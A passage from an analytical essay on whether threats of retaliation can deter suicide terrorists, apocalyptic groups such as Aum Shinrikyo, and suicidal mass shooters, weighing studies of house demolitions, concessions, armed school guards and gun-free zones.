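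Finding out whether occupation makes suicide attacks more likely requires comparing the share of attacks against occupation that are suicide attacks with the same share among attacks with other motives. Pape's data instead show that 178 of 188 suicide attacks were directed against occupation. He mentions 4,155 terrorist attacks in total, but his data do not show how many of the other 3,967 were directed against occupation.

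If all the nonsuicide attacks were against occupation, then only 4 percent of attacks against occupation were suicide attacks (178 of 4,145), compared with all ten of the others. Occupation would lower the proportion of suicide attacks by 0.957. If none of the nonsuicide attacks were against occupation, then every attack against occupation was a suicide attack, compared with almost none of the others, and occupation would raise the proportion by nearly 1. (Ashworth and colleagues give 0.944 for this upper limit, but the exact counts give 0.997.) The data are compatible with almost any relationship between these extremes.

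Pape (2008) replied in *Methods and Findings in the Study of Suicide Terrorism* that the charge was simply wrong, arguing that his sample was not biased because he had collected every suicide attack. In passages quoted in Good Authority's *Reassessing the Reassessment of the Logic of Suicide Terrorism*, he conceded that the 2003 article made no explicit effort to measure causal effects, but said that his 2005 book, *Dying to Win*, did compare cases with and without suicide attacks. He also argued that occupation was a necessary condition for suicide terrorism, though he added in a letter to a Chicago newspaper that he was not claiming it was sufficient.

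Ashworth and colleagues replied that even a complete list of suicide attacks includes no cases without attacks for comparison. Everyone who died in a city last week drank water, but that does not show that water is dangerous. They also noted that in 1986 the same method would have made Shia extremism look like a necessary condition for suicide attacks, because Hezbollah had carried out nearly all of them so far. The Tamil Tigers carried out their first suicide attack the following year. Ashworth and colleagues also counted 50 suicide attacks in Pakistan from 2003 onward, although Pakistan was not a democracy and no foreign democracy was occupying it.

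Ashworth and colleagues are right about what causes groups to adopt suicide attacks. Their objection also weakens the evidence from Pape's success rate, because he did not compare suicide campaigns with similar ones that used only ordinary violence. It does much less damage to his evidence that leaders start and stop campaigns for political reasons, because that evidence comes from what the leaders did during the campaigns. The attacks in Pakistan show that the pattern he found of suicide campaigns targeting democracies did not last, so data ending in 2001 are a poor guide to who uses this tactic now.

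### Whether the attackers want to die

Pape's argument about leaders does not explain why anyone volunteers. According to Sheehan (2014), most researchers in political science and international relations have assumed that suicide terrorists are not suicidal, but psychologically normal people who sacrifice themselves for a cause. The criminologist Adam Lankford (2014) disagrees. In *Précis of The Myth of Martyrdom*, he accepts that circumstances shape these attackers but argues that they psychologically resemble other people who kill themselves.

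Sela and Shackelford (2014), in *The myth of the myth of martyrdom*, argued that neither theory nor evidence supported Lankford's case well, and that he gave too little weight to religious belief. One of his studies also combined terrorist attacks in the United States with rampage, workplace and school attacks, according to the systematic review *Mental disorder, psychological problems and terrorist behaviour*. We can learn little about people whom Hamas recruited by studying suicidal school shooters.

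Pape observes that attackers are married and single, educated and uneducated, and aged from 13 to 47. This shows only that no simple profile fits them. People who kill themselves for private reasons are just as varied, so the observation is not evidence against Lankford, although it is sometimes also cited against him.

More recent evidence supports Lankford. Varaine (2023), in *Dying to die*, compared suicide terrorists in the United States from 1948 to 2017 with other terrorists. The suicide terrorists were more likely to have suffered child abuse, grown up without one or both parents, or had relationship troubles, all known risk factors for suicide. The comparison group makes this a better test, but the study still shows only a difference in risk. The result also may not apply to Palestinian or Tamil attackers, whom organizations recruited during a war.

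Both views can be partly right, since calculating leaders could recruit suicidal volunteers. A volunteer who wants to die might respond to treatment or a reason to live, but political concessions might mean little to him. Concessions could matter a great deal to someone who would rather live but puts the cause first. Threatening the attacker with death does not help in either case.

### House demolitions in the second Palestinian uprising

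Israel tried to deter suicide attackers by threatening what they would leave behind. During the second Palestinian uprising, which began in 2000, its army demolished the homes of suicide attackers and of people it accused of planning attacks, sending the attackers or helping them. The policy goes back to British emergency regulations of 1945. Israel had suspended it in 1998 and resumed it in October 2001 by demolishing the home of a man who had killed 21 people in Tel Aviv.

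Benmelech, Berrebi and Klor (2015), in *Counter-Suicide-Terrorism*, tested whether these punitive demolitions worked. They had the date and place of all 628 carried out by the end of 2005, and the home towns of 150 suicide attackers. They also had records from 2004 and 2005 of what they call precautionary demolitions, in which the army destroyed houses because of their location, such as near the Egyptian border or overlooking a road, rather than because of anything their owners had done.

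Benmelech and colleagues compared each district with itself over time, because the most violent districts had both more attackers and more demolitions, which would make a simple comparison between districts misleading. They tested whether fewer attackers than usual came from a district in the month after it had more demolitions than usual. They also adjusted for year-to-year changes that affected every district and, in some versions, for curfews and Palestinian deaths.

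Each additional punitive demolition was associated with about 6 percent fewer suicide attackers from the district in the following month. An increase of one standard deviation, or about two houses, was associated with 11.7 percent fewer. For precautionary demolitions, an increase of one standard deviation, or about eight houses, was associated with 48.7 percent more attackers. This figure is larger mainly because it covers more houses. Each additional precautionary demolition was associated with roughly 5 percent more attackers, so the two associations were similar in size per house.

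The evidence on precautionary demolitions is much weaker. It covers less than two years and few suicide attackers. The increase is statistically significant only if the analysis leaves out Rafah, the town on the Egyptian border where the army destroyed hundreds of houses, and groups the data by district rather than by town. An increase is still plausible, because these families could lose their homes whatever they did.

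The main difficulty with the finding about punitive demolitions is that something else might have reduced the attacks, since the army often did several things at once after a bombing. Benmelech and colleagues removed the cases in which a demolition directly followed an attack from the same town, and the estimate fell only slightly. Only 20 of the 628 demolitions came immediately after an attack. The timing of the rest depended largely on how long the army took to establish a suspect's role and get permission from Israel's Supreme Court. The researchers also checked whether militants were lying low after an attack and found no consistent sign of it.

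The analysis could not adjust for arrests, because the available figures did not show where they took place. This is a serious gap because an army needs good intelligence and control of the area to demolish a particular suspect's house, and both would also help it arrest his associates. Some of the apparent deterrence may therefore be incapacitation.

The effect was also brief and local. It was clear after one month, then shrank toward zero over the following months. Demolitions in neighboring districts made no measurable difference, even though the policy applied everywhere. Someone calmly weighing the danger to his family would not forget it after a few weeks or ignore a demolition in the next district. Benmelech and colleagues suggest that attackers may be short-sighted, or that the humiliation of walking past a ruined house may discourage people from acting.

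The demolitions may also have influenced people other than the attackers. There were more than four times as many demolished houses as suicide attackers, so most of the houses must have belonged to other people, including living suspects. Of 114 attackers whose local commander's location is known, 103 came from the same district as the commander. An operative who sent someone else to die and hoped to return home himself had reason to worry about his house. Israeli officials also said that some relatives had contacted the army to stop a planned attack and save their homes. In such cases, the threat of demolition could prevent an attack through the family even if it had no effect on the attacker.

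The policy punishes people for what someone else did. About 4,070 people lived in the 628 houses, including parents and children who had broken no law, although Benmelech and colleagues call the policy "selective" because it targets known offenders. Human rights organizations told Israel's Supreme Court that the demolitions were a war crime, citing the Fourth Geneva Convention, which forbids an occupying state to destroy property unless military operations make it absolutely necessary. The government relied on that exception, and the court repeatedly declined to intervene.

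The benefit was also small in absolute terms. An average district produced about 0.15 suicide attackers a month, so a 6 percent reduction amounts to roughly one fewer attacker for every 114 demolitions. In Nablus, the town that produced the most attackers, the reduction would be about one for every 36. Both figures are rough and hold only if the whole effect is causal. The objection that a state should not deliberately punish innocent people would apply even if the benefit were larger.

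### Repression and concessions

Benmelech and colleagues studied one kind of punishment and one kind of attack. Dugan and Chenoweth asked whether Israeli policy as a whole affected Palestinian attacks of all kinds, and whether rewards for restraint reduced them more than punishment did. In the decision rule, such rewards raise V, the value of not attacking.

They used software to search more than 243,000 Reuters articles from 1987 to 2004, and research assistants checked the results by hand. This gave them 6,070 Israeli government actions, which they rated from full concessions to deadly force. Lifting a curfew counted as conciliatory, for example, and a missile strike as repressive. They compared each month's actions with the number of attacks in the following month, adjusting for attacks in the previous four months.

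During the second uprising, each additional conciliatory action was associated with about 5 percent fewer attacks the next month, and each additional repressive action with about 2 percent more. Repression as a whole was not associated with fewer attacks in any of the three periods studied.

In the first uprising (1987–93) and the calmer years that followed, small numbers of conciliatory actions were associated with more attacks, and only larger numbers with fewer. In the researchers' equation for the first uprising, expected attacks rise until there are about seven conciliatory actions a month and then fall, but the average month had four. Attacks do not drop below the level expected with no concessions until there are about 15. The researchers suggest that Palestinians may have doubted the sincerity of a few isolated gestures. Militants may also have seen the gestures as weakness and pushed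 for more.

The effect of concessions also seemed to depend on who benefited. During the second uprising, measures that helped Palestinians in general, such as announcing a troop withdrawal, were associated with fewer attacks, while concessions to particular militants, such as releasing prisoners, had no clear effect.

Alimi and Maney (2022) cast doubt on part of this in *Rethinking Moving beyond Deterrence*. They re-examined the first uprising using mainly declassified Israeli security records and found no support for the idea that concessions reduced attacks. They argue that news reports are distorted because governments publicize concessions and try to hide repression. Their study does not cover the second uprising, where the original result was strongest, but Dugan and Chenoweth relied on news reports for that period too.

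The finding that repression did not reduce attacks is compatible with the demolition study. Dugan and Chenoweth grouped punitive demolitions with curfews, raids and air strikes, and a small, brief benefit from one policy could easily disappear in the total. Benmelech and colleagues also found that curfews were associated with more suicide attacks and that targeted killings had no consistent effect. Militants might also have replaced suicide bombings with other attacks, which only Dugan and Chenoweth would have counted.

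### Can people who are willing to die be deterred?

Threats of death or imprisonment cannot deter a suicide attacker. Other threats of retaliation might still prevent an attack if the attacker cares about anything he leaves behind, or if someone else has a say in whether the attack goes ahead.

The second assumption is usually wrong about organized campaigns. Leaders who want to live, keep their followers and gain territory have much to lose. Hamas's decisions in 1994 and 1995 show that leaders can call off attacks when doing so serves their goals. Those decisions are better evidence that leaders respond to incentives than that they fear punishment, because Israel was making concessions at the time.

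The first assumption probably varies from one attacker to another. The demolition study gives some evidence that threats to homes and families can prevent attacks, but it cannot show how much of the effect came from the attackers themselves. A government also cannot simply make up for a weak threat by punishing more people, because harsh treatment of a whole population may raise L but can also lower V, by making life without resistance less bearable, and raise G, by making revenge more attractive. If those changes outweigh the increase in L, the punishment produces more attackers than it deters.

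## Apocalyptic groups and the wish for general destruction

A suicide attacker usually wants his side to outlive him and win, which gives a government something to threaten. An apocalyptic attacker wants general destruction or is willing to accept it, so threatening his country, movement or family adds little deterrence if his own plan would destroy them anyway. If he thinks the destruction will bring about a better world, L in the decision rule may even be negative.

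Many apocalyptic believers are content to wait for God or nature to end the world. Few of those who would help end it want everyone to die. *Existential Terrorism* (Kallenborn and Ackerman, 2023) describes RISE, a radical environmental group that hoped to kill off humanity and repopulate the Earth with a few enlightened revolutionaries. Such a group needs a habitable planet and some living members, so a defender still has something to threaten.

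### "Easy nukes" and the apocalyptic residual

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks what would have happened if nuclear weapons had been easy to make. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Building a bomb turned out to require material that is very hard to produce, but Bostrom imagines a world in which a piece of glass, some metal and a battery would have been enough.

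Szilard would have tried to keep this secret, but other physicists would eventually have made the same discovery. A government that closed its physics departments would have made people wonder why. After the first cities were destroyed, it might have confiscated glass and batteries, searched homes, and executed anyone who kept the materials. Bostrom calls this the optimistic scenario. In the pessimistic one, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody can build a bomb any more.

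Bostrom's "apocalyptic residual" consists of the actors who would destroy civilization even if doing so badly harmed them. He thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to it, which would mean over 8,000 people in a world of 8 billion. If each of them destroyed a city, civilization would not survive. He concludes that deterrence would be inadequate for sufficiently destructive technologies, even if the police were certain to catch every perpetrator. States would have to watch people closely enough to stop them while they were still preparing. He says it is an open question whether any such technology remains to be discovered.

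### Does the argument show that threats cannot protect us?

Bostrom's reasoning about deterrence has four premises and a conclusion:

1. In a large population, some people will want to cause mass destruction whatever happens to them.
2. Threats of retaliation will not stop those people.
3. Some of them will have the means.
4. The attacks they carry out will be enough to devastate civilization.
5. Therefore threats of retaliation cannot protect civilization.

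The first premise is very likely true, but nobody knows how many such people there are. Bostrom offers no data for his figure of one in a million. He argues from the variety of human motives, including ideological hatred, revenge, delusion, extortion and curiosity. But an extortionist wants to survive and use the money, and someone who is merely curious may not be willing to die. Threats could deter many of these people, so the undeterrable group must be smaller than the group with a motive.

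The second premise is true by definition if "whatever happens to them" is taken literally. Bostrom's definition is looser and also covers people who are determined but not indifferent to retaliation. A larger threat might stop some of them.

The third premise depends on how many people could carry out the attack. If that number is N and a share p of the population belongs to the residual, the chance that at least one of the N would want to carry it out is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

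| People with the means | Chance if one in a million is willing | Chance if one in a billion is willing |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% | 0.001% |
| 1 million | 63% | 0.1% |
| 8 billion | almost 100% | almost 100% |

The size of the residual matters a great deal while few people have the means to attack, but hardly at all if everyone has them and one attacker is enough. The formula assumes that the wish to destroy is unrelated to the ability to do so, which may be wrong in either direction. Severe mental illness could make an attack harder, but a determined group can recruit experts. Bostrom agrees that if a new technology at first required rare skills and equipment, screening people with access could reduce the danger for several years.

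Whether the fourth premise holds depends on the weapon. Bostrom counts civilization as devastated if at least 15 percent of the world's people die or if world output falls by more than half for over a decade. With easy nukes, hundreds of people acting separately could cause that much damage. If a team of five needed a year to build one small bomb, he thinks the great majority of cities might escape destruction.

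Reducing the number of willing attackers might also be possible, but Bostrom doubts that it would help much. He estimates that halving their number would lower the risk by only 5 or 10 percent, because we are so uncertain how many attackers it would take. Suppose the number needed is between 1 and 100,000, and is as likely to be between 1 and 10 as between 10 and 100, and so on for each tenfold range. Then 8,000 willing attackers would have a 78 percent chance of being enough, 4,000 would have a 72 percent chance, and eight would have an 18 percent chance. This is a good argument against relying on modest reductions, but a very large reduction would still be worthwhile if anyone knew how to achieve it.

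In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković replies to Bostrom that the residual of people who want to destroy the world is not fixed. He suggests that totalitarian governments and ideologies radicalize many of them, and that resisting totalitarianism and deradicalizing individuals could reduce their number. He also worries that surveillance on the scale Bostrom describes might itself become totalitarian and create more such people. His main example is Ye Wenjie, a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, who turns against humanity after Red Guards beat her father to death. The example makes this path believable, but because it is fictional, it isn't evidence of how many people take it. Ćirković is surely right that people can come to want destruction and can also change their minds, so prevention is possible in principle.

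Bostrom's argument shows that threats of retaliation would not be enough against a catastrophic weapon that almost anyone could make. They might still prevent many attacks, and they are more likely to work against weapons that only an organized group can build, because a group can lose its leaders, members and plans.

### What Aum Shinrikyo believed

The Japanese religious movement Aum Shinrikyo is the best-known group that tried to bring about the end of the world. It began in 1984 as a small yoga and meditation group led by Shoko Asahara. According to the World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Aum Shinrikyō Timeline*, it may have had 10,000 members in Japan at its peak, of whom about 1,100 lived in its communes by 1995.

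Asahara first taught that Aum could prevent a global catastrophe if enough people became enlightened. Too few joined, and in February 1990 all the group's candidates lost badly in a parliamentary election. That spring he announced that the catastrophe was now inevitable and that very few people, his followers, would survive it. By then he also taught that killing an opponent of Aum could be a kindness, because it saved the victim from bad karma and ages in hell. Members with scientific training began making biological and chemical weapons.

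The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton told Tricycle that Aum differed from other end-of-the-world groups because it tried to bring the end about. Time's *Shoko Asahara* (1995), drawing on police interrogations of 34 senior members, reported that by March 1994 Asahara seemed more interested in starting a world war than in surviving one.

Aum's leaders seem to have expected to survive the apocalypse. Asahara had talked of building a nuclear shelter, and taught that spiritual training would help his followers survive weapons that would kill 90 percent of city dwellers. In June 1994 Aum set up its own government, with 22 ministries and Asahara as "sacred ruler," which suggests that its leaders expected there to be people left to govern.

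Aum also tried hard to avoid punishment. Its members covered up the death of a follower during religious exercises in 1988, then murdered another who planned to reveal it. In 1989 members killed a lawyer who was investigating the group, along with his wife and infant son, and Aum denied any involvement. It also denied responsibility for a 1994 nerve gas attack in the city of Matsumoto, which killed seven people and was aimed at judges hearing a case against the group. At his trial Asahara blamed his disciples.

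People indifferent to retaliation don't need secrecy. For years Aum's leaders went unpunished for murder, so they probably thought the chance of being identified (a) was low. Their early crimes may therefore have stemmed as much from an expectation of anonymity as from apocalyptic belief.

### How a police raid hastened the Tokyo attack

By early 1995 newspapers were linking Aum to the Matsumoto attack, and in March the police prepared to raid its buildings. On March 20 five members released the nerve gas sarin on subway trains passing through Kasumigaseki, the station next to police headquarters. *Tokyo Subway Sarin Gas Attacks*, from Japan's Ministry of Justice, states that the attack killed 13 people and injured more than 5,800, and that Asahara ordered it to prevent a raid.

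Several other accounts agree. The Los Angeles Times' *Japan Prosecutors Begin Laying Out Case Against Guru* reported in 1996 that prosecutors described the attack as a diversion meant to cause mass confusion in Tokyo. The court that sentenced Asahara to death in 2004 found that he and his aides had planned it in a limousine two days beforehand, according to WorldWide Religious News' *Breakdown of district court ruling on Aum guru Asahara*. *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995), a report by the staff of a United States Senate subcommittee, said that Aum sympathizers in the Japanese military had warned the group of a raid planned for March 20. The police postponed the raid because of the attack and carried it out on March 22, a delay of two days if the Senate staff had the original date right.

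These accounts probably rely on many of the same confessions, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The World Religions and Spirituality Project also raises the possibility that Aum meant the attack as the first act of its cosmic war, but considers an attempt to disrupt the police more likely. Asahara may not have separated the two motives, since he believed that evil forces, including the Japanese government, were out to destroy his movement.

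It is less certain what Aum would have done without the raid. Time reported police leaks suggesting that Aum had planned a larger series of attacks, on government buildings and the Imperial Palace, for November. If so, the prospect of a raid brought the violence forward by about eight months. But press leaks soon after a shocking crime are poor evidence of a secretive group's plans.

An example shows why a group in this position might hurry. Suppose it values a successful attack at 100 and has a 30 percent chance of success now, but would have a 60 percent chance after eight more months of preparation. It expects the authorities to destroy it eventually whatever it does, so retaliation doesn't affect its choice between attacking now and waiting.

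Attacking now is worth 30 to the group. Waiting is worth 60 multiplied by the chance that it will still be free to attack in eight months. If the group puts that chance at 90 percent, waiting is worth 54, so it waits. If news of a raid lowers the chance to 20 percent, waiting is worth 12, so it attacks at once. As with the cornered attacker, a harsher punishment would make no difference.

The planned raid was meant to incapacitate Aum. Unlike a deterrent threat, incapacitation works best if the attacker learns of it too late to respond. Calling off the raid would have left Aum with its weapons, so it would have been better to act sooner and prevent leaks.

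The raids and arrests that followed ended Aum's ability to carry out such attacks. The World Religions and Spirituality Project reports that 80 to 90 percent of members then left, although the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations had seen no dramatic loss of members in Japan by October 1995. Those who stayed in its successor groups renounced violence. This supports Ćirković's point that people can leave the residual, but many ordinary members had known nothing about the weapons and may never have been part of the residual.

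Reader (2012), in *Globally Aum*, describes how Aum's attack convinced many American officials that future terrorists would be religious, apocalyptic and unrestrained in their use of chemical and biological weapons. A minority of specialists thought this was an overreaction, and some later argued that it had distracted the United States from ordinary methods such as hijacking. Aum did try to kill large numbers of people without warning, but its leaders feared the police, which does not fit the picture of unrestrained fanatics.

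### Islamic State and the town of Dabiq

Islamic State, the jihadist group that seized large parts of Iraq and Syria in 2014, held apocalyptic beliefs but also had a great deal to lose. It named its English-language magazine after Dabiq, a Syrian town where, according to a prophecy, a great battle will take place before the end of the world. It also collected taxes, sold oil and ran courts. Its claim to have restored the caliphate, a state ruling over all Muslims, depended on holding territory.

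When rebels backed by Turkey advanced on Dabiq in October 2016, Islamic State told its followers that the prophesied battle was still to come, and its fighters withdrew after little fighting. They then defended Mosul, a far more valuable city, for about nine months. They may have left Dabiq because they could not hold it, but the retreat shows that they could postpone the prophesied battle when it did not suit them.

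Islamic State held territory, which made it easy to find and hurt, but it still organized the attacks that killed 130 people in and around Paris in November 2015. By then a US-led coalition that intended to destroy the group had been bombing it for more than a year. Restraint would probably not have saved its territory, so the threat of losing it gave the group little reason to hold back. The coalition and its local allies eventually took the territory by force.

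### How likely is an attempt to destroy humanity to succeed?

Kallenborn and Ackerman conclude that terrorists are extremely unlikely to destroy humanity or cause civilization to collapse in the near to medium term, but that it is theoretically possible. Their judgment is preliminary and qualitative, based on the motives and abilities an attack would require.

They agree with Bostrom that, among 8 billion people, at least a handful almost certainly want to exterminate humanity. But they think a lone individual would currently find this much harder than a group would, and most members of a group would have to share the aim. Few ideologies could unite people around it. The candidates they discuss are the belief that a corrupt world must perish to make way for a better one, a form of environmentalism in which humanity is a disease, and the philosophical view that all human life should be ended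 to prevent suffering. They know of no violent group that has explicitly adopted the last.

When the task requires a team, the risk is lower because the members must share a motive. This requirement would not lower the risk in Bostrom's thought experiment, where each attacker can act alone.

Limited ability also holds back groups that want general destruction. Aum had trained scientists and, by Japanese government estimates, about $1 billion in assets, yet its deadliest attack killed 13 people. Kallenborn and Ackerman assume in their forecast that the necessary expertise will remain hard to obtain, but they name artificial intelligence among the advances that could considerably lower the barriers. Their reassurance about the near term could therefore become outdated even if the number of people who want to destroy the world does not grow.

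Terrorists might also contribute to a global catastrophe without wanting one. Kallenborn and Ackerman give the example of an attack that provokes a government into removing the safeguards on a dangerous technology. This would take less skill but depend on a very unlikely chain of events. Such attackers could have ordinary political aims and people they wanted to protect, so a threat of retaliation might still deter them.

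## Lone attackers who intend to die

Unlike most suicide terrorists, a lone killer who intends to die has no leaders a government could threaten and often no cause it could defeat. He may also have wanted to die before he thought of attacking anyone.

Lankford and his critics dispute whether suicide terrorists are suicidal in this sense. CNA (2024), an American research organization, cites a study of far-right and jihadi attacks in the United States in which suicide attackers were no more likely than other attackers to have attempted suicide before. The evidence about people who carry out public shootings is much clearer. The US Secret Service studied school shootings from 1974 to 2000 and found that at least 78 percent of the shooters had considered suicide or shown suicidal behavior before the attack.

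### What a wish to die changes

An attacker who wants the police to kill him has a negative L in the decision rule, so retaliation makes the attack more attractive. In the worked example, changing L from 200 to −50 raises the value of attacking from −104 to 76. For an attacker who is merely indifferent, the value is 40.

A wish to die does not by itself explain an attack, because a person can die without hurting anyone else. That option is part of V, the value of not attacking. If someone values death equally either way, that value adds the same amount to both sides of the rule and cancels out, so the attack must offer him something more, such as revenge or fame. *A Systematic Review Comparing the Pre-event Behaviours of Suicide by Mass Violence* describes one theory, in which people who blame themselves for their troubles tend toward suicide alone, while those who blame others are more likely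 to attack.

In 2023, a shooter killed three children and three adults at a Nashville school. The Metro Nashville Police Department's *Investigative Case Summary* (2025) describes the attacker as highly suicidal but concludes that the motive was notoriety. The attacker was afraid of being forgotten, and had written that someone who only wanted to die would not need to attack anyone.

The wish to die also came and went. The attacker postponed the shooting several times, partly to finish college and look for work as an artist. In the rule, those hopes raised V. Detectives saw the delays as signs of ambivalence and noted that the attack came only after the alternatives had failed. An eight-week treatment program in 2019 seemed to help briefly. The hospital recommended another in 2021, but the family had no insurance to cover it and could not afford it.

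After following another mass killer's trial, this attacker dreaded being captured alive and hoped to be killed by another inmate if imprisoned. L was therefore negative for death but positive for imprisonment. The threat of prison still deters such a person only weakly, because anyone ready to commit suicide can escape a punishment he considers worse than death. This lowers r, the chance in the rule that the threatened punishment follows.

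### How many mass shooters intend to die

The Violence Project, a research group, keeps a database of American public shootings in which at least four people died. The National Institute of Justice's *Public Mass Shootings* (2022) reports that 30 percent of the 172 shooters from 1966 to 2019 were suicidal before the attack, and another 39 percent during it. Around 59 percent died; about 38 percent killed themselves and police killed 20 percent.

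Counting the shooters who intended to die gives a different figure from counting those who died, partly because some who intend to die survive. The Violence Project's *Health and Mental Health* reports that 84 percent of the shooters who intended to die did so. Others die without having shown any earlier sign of wanting to. Among the 25 most recent entries in The Violence Project's *Mass Shooter Database*, which run from March 2021 to August 2025, 11 shooters had been suicidal at some point beforehand, and police took four of them alive. Another 13 had no recorded history of suicidality, but four of them killed themselves.

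The shooters who became suicidal only during the attack are hard to interpret. A man who shoots himself when the police arrive may have planned to die all along, or he may have decided then that he preferred death to prison. The second man cares about punishment, so a threat might have influenced him earlier. The database's website labels 69 percent of shooters as having "prior suicidality", but the National Institute of Justice reaches that total only by including those who became suicidal during the attack.

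Six of the 25 recent shooters fled the scene, which suggests that at least some of them hoped to get away. Peterson therefore goes too far in saying that every one of these attacks was meant as a "final act", ending in suicide, death by police fire or life in prison, a claim reported in The Violence Project's *How suicide prevention may help stop mass killers before they start shooting*.

Figures for school shooters vary even more, because researchers define the group differently:

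| Group | Number of shooters | Suicidal, as the researchers define it | Killed themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public shooters who killed at least four people, 1966–2019 | 172 | 69% | 38% |
| Active shooters in schools, 2000–2025 | 35 | 74% | 40% |
| Juvenile school shooters, 1990–2016 | 253 | 16% | at most 16% |

The middle row comes from Densley and Peterson's *Trends and Recommendations*, which excludes gang violence, domestic disputes and shootings during other crimes. The bottom row comes from *School Shootings and Suicide* (2024), by Sanders, Chermak and colleagues in *Crime & Delinquency*. Their database covers every American school shooting that injured at least one person, including the quarrels between students that Densley and Peterson excluded. According to a summary in the newsletter tacticalscience, *Two Variables Explain the Suicide School Shooter*, 40 of the 253 juveniles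 either died by suicide or had attempted, threatened or planned it, so at most 40 died by suicide.

According to the National Institute of Justice, 92 percent of school students who committed mass shootings were suicidal. That figure describes only about 13 people, because schools account for under 8 percent of the shootings in the database behind that figure. Most young people who set out to kill many people at school seem to want to die, though most who fire a gun there do not.

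### Armed guards in schools

An armed guard might not deter these attackers if many of them want to die. *Presence of Armed School Officials and Fatal and Nonfatal Gunshot Injuries* (Peterson, Densley and Erickson, 2021) examined 133 American school shootings and attempted shootings from 1980 to 2019. It included cases in which someone intentionally shot a person in a school building during the school day, or arrived heavily armed and intending to fire indiscriminately. An armed guard was present in 29 of the 123 cases with this information.

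Peterson and colleagues compared the number of people killed and injured with and without a guard, adjusting for the type and location of the school, the number of shooters, and the number and kinds of weapons. Injuries did not differ significantly, but deaths were significantly higher where a guard was present. They write that the death rate was 2.83 times greater, although the ratio in their results is 2.96, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.43 to 6.13. The interval is wide because there were few cases with guards and a handful of very deadly shootings strongly affect the average.

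The study includes only schools where someone attacked or tried to, so it leaves out any shooting that a guard deterred and cannot show whether guards prevent shootings. Peterson and colleagues acknowledge this, but they also write that the data suggest no association between armed officers and deterrence, a conclusion this sample cannot support.

Guards could save lives and still produce this result. Suppose a group of schools without guards has ten shootings, eight that kill one person each and two that kill six each. That makes 20 deaths, or two per shooting. A similar group of schools hires guards, who deter the eight less determined attackers but not the other two. These schools have 12 deaths, or six per shooting. Deaths per shooting are three times as high, but eight fewer people die.

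Other explanations are possible. Schools may hire guards because they already face more danger, and Peterson and colleagues had no data on the surrounding communities. An attacker who expects a guard may prepare for one in ways the adjustments don't account for. Peterson and colleagues point to the "weapons effect", the finding that the presence of a weapon makes people more aggressive. They also suggest that suicidal shooters may see an armed officer as "an incentive rather than a deterrent".

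Under the decision rule, that last explanation requires the attacker to value being shot dead enough to outweigh his lower chance of success. Suppose a guard lowers that chance from 50 to 20 percent and raises the chance that the attacker is shot dead from 40 to 90 percent. With the other values from the worked example, the attack's value falls from 40 to 10 for someone who is indifferent to being shot dead, but rises from 80 to 100 for someone who counts it as a gain of 100. The guard makes the attack more attractive only if the attacker counts being shot dead as a gain of more than 60.

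A wish to die is not enough to attract a shooter to a guard, since he can kill himself. He must want someone else to kill him. Some attackers may, but in The Violence Project's data almost twice as many killed themselves as were killed by police. Peterson and colleagues also did not test whether the association was stronger for suicidal shooters, as it should be if guards attract them. Their explanation is possible, but the study gives little reason to prefer it to the others.

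A better design compares schools that had shootings with schools that did not. The epidemiologist Charles Branas and the public health researcher Sonali Rajan did this with 648 schools, half of which had a shooting between 2015 and 2023. Columbia Magazine's *What Will It Take to Prevent School Shootings?* reports that police presence was associated with a higher chance of a shooting, and metal detectors with a lower one. The researchers do not conclude that police cause shootings. Places with a strong gun culture may be more likely both to put officers in schools and to have students with guns at home. The study examined 27 security measures, so one or two could show an association by chance. Because most of the shootings grew out of disputes, the results may not apply to suicidal attackers. An economist who has studied school police extensively told Undark, for *Are Schools With Armed Police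 Actually Safer* (2024), that we don't know whether they prevent shootings.

Guards who deter nobody can still be useful for defense and incapacitation. RAND's *Bystander and Security Response* reports 11 cases in which someone stopped the attacker by shooting him, and in nine of those the shooter was a security guard or an off-duty officer. In four other cases, the attacker targeted guards and killed them.

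### Do obstacles affect the choice of target?

Even an attacker who wants to die may want to succeed first. The Nashville attacker feared that someone would step in and end the attack early, and chose the school partly because the people there seemed unlikely to fight back. The attacker rejected other places, in some cases because success seemed too unlikely. These choices show sensitivity to q in the rule. Detectives credit the school's staff with limiting the number of deaths, so precautions reduced the harm although they did not prevent the attack.

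Other evidence suggests that obstacles have little influence on most shooters. The political scientist Louis Klarevas told Columbia Magazine that attackers don't often choose targets by how vulnerable they look, because their grievances concern particular places or people. Of the 35 active shooters in Densley and Peterson's data, 28 were current or former students of the school they attacked. Better defenses at a school may not send an attacker with that kind of attachment elsewhere.

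In August 2025, a former student attacked a Catholic school's church in Minneapolis. The attacker found the doors locked, fired through the windows, killing two children, and then committed suicide. The locks may have saved lives by keeping the attacker outside, but they did not stop the attack.

A related dispute is whether mass killers are more likely to strike where guns are banned. In *Mass Shooters Prefer Gun-Free Zones*, a Heritage Foundation commentary, Tyrrell (2016) argued that they are. Counting shootings in such places does not settle the question, because many ordinary public places ban guns. To address this, Reeping, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Gun-free zones and active shootings in the United States*, matched each of 150 establishments where active shootings took place from 2014 to 2020 with one of the same type, in the same county, where none did.

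Guns were banned in 48 percent of the places that had shootings and 61 percent of those that did not. Allowing for the matching, the odds of a shooting in a gun-free place were 0.38 times those elsewhere, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.19 to 0.73. This is good evidence against the idea that gun-free places attract shooters in general. It is weaker evidence that the bans prevent shootings, since places that ban guns may differ in other ways. The study did not analyze suicidal attackers separately.

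These findings are compatible. A grievance or an attachment probably limits the places an attacker considers to a few, and his chance of success may then affect which of them he picks. Better defenses could therefore influence someone with several acceptable targets but would have less effect on someone who cares about only one.

### "Nihilistic violent extremism"

American officials recently began using a new category for some attackers without a conventional political cause. According to Just Security, federal charging documents define "nihilistic violent extremism" as crime in pursuit of political, social or religious goals that come mainly from "a hatred of society at large and a desire to bring about its collapse". Klippenstein reports in *Pre-Teen Terrorists* that the FBI's director, Kash Patel, testified that domestic terrorism investigations had risen by 300 percent and that "a large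 chunk" of them belonged to this category. The rise could reflect more violence, a broader definition, or more attention from investigators.

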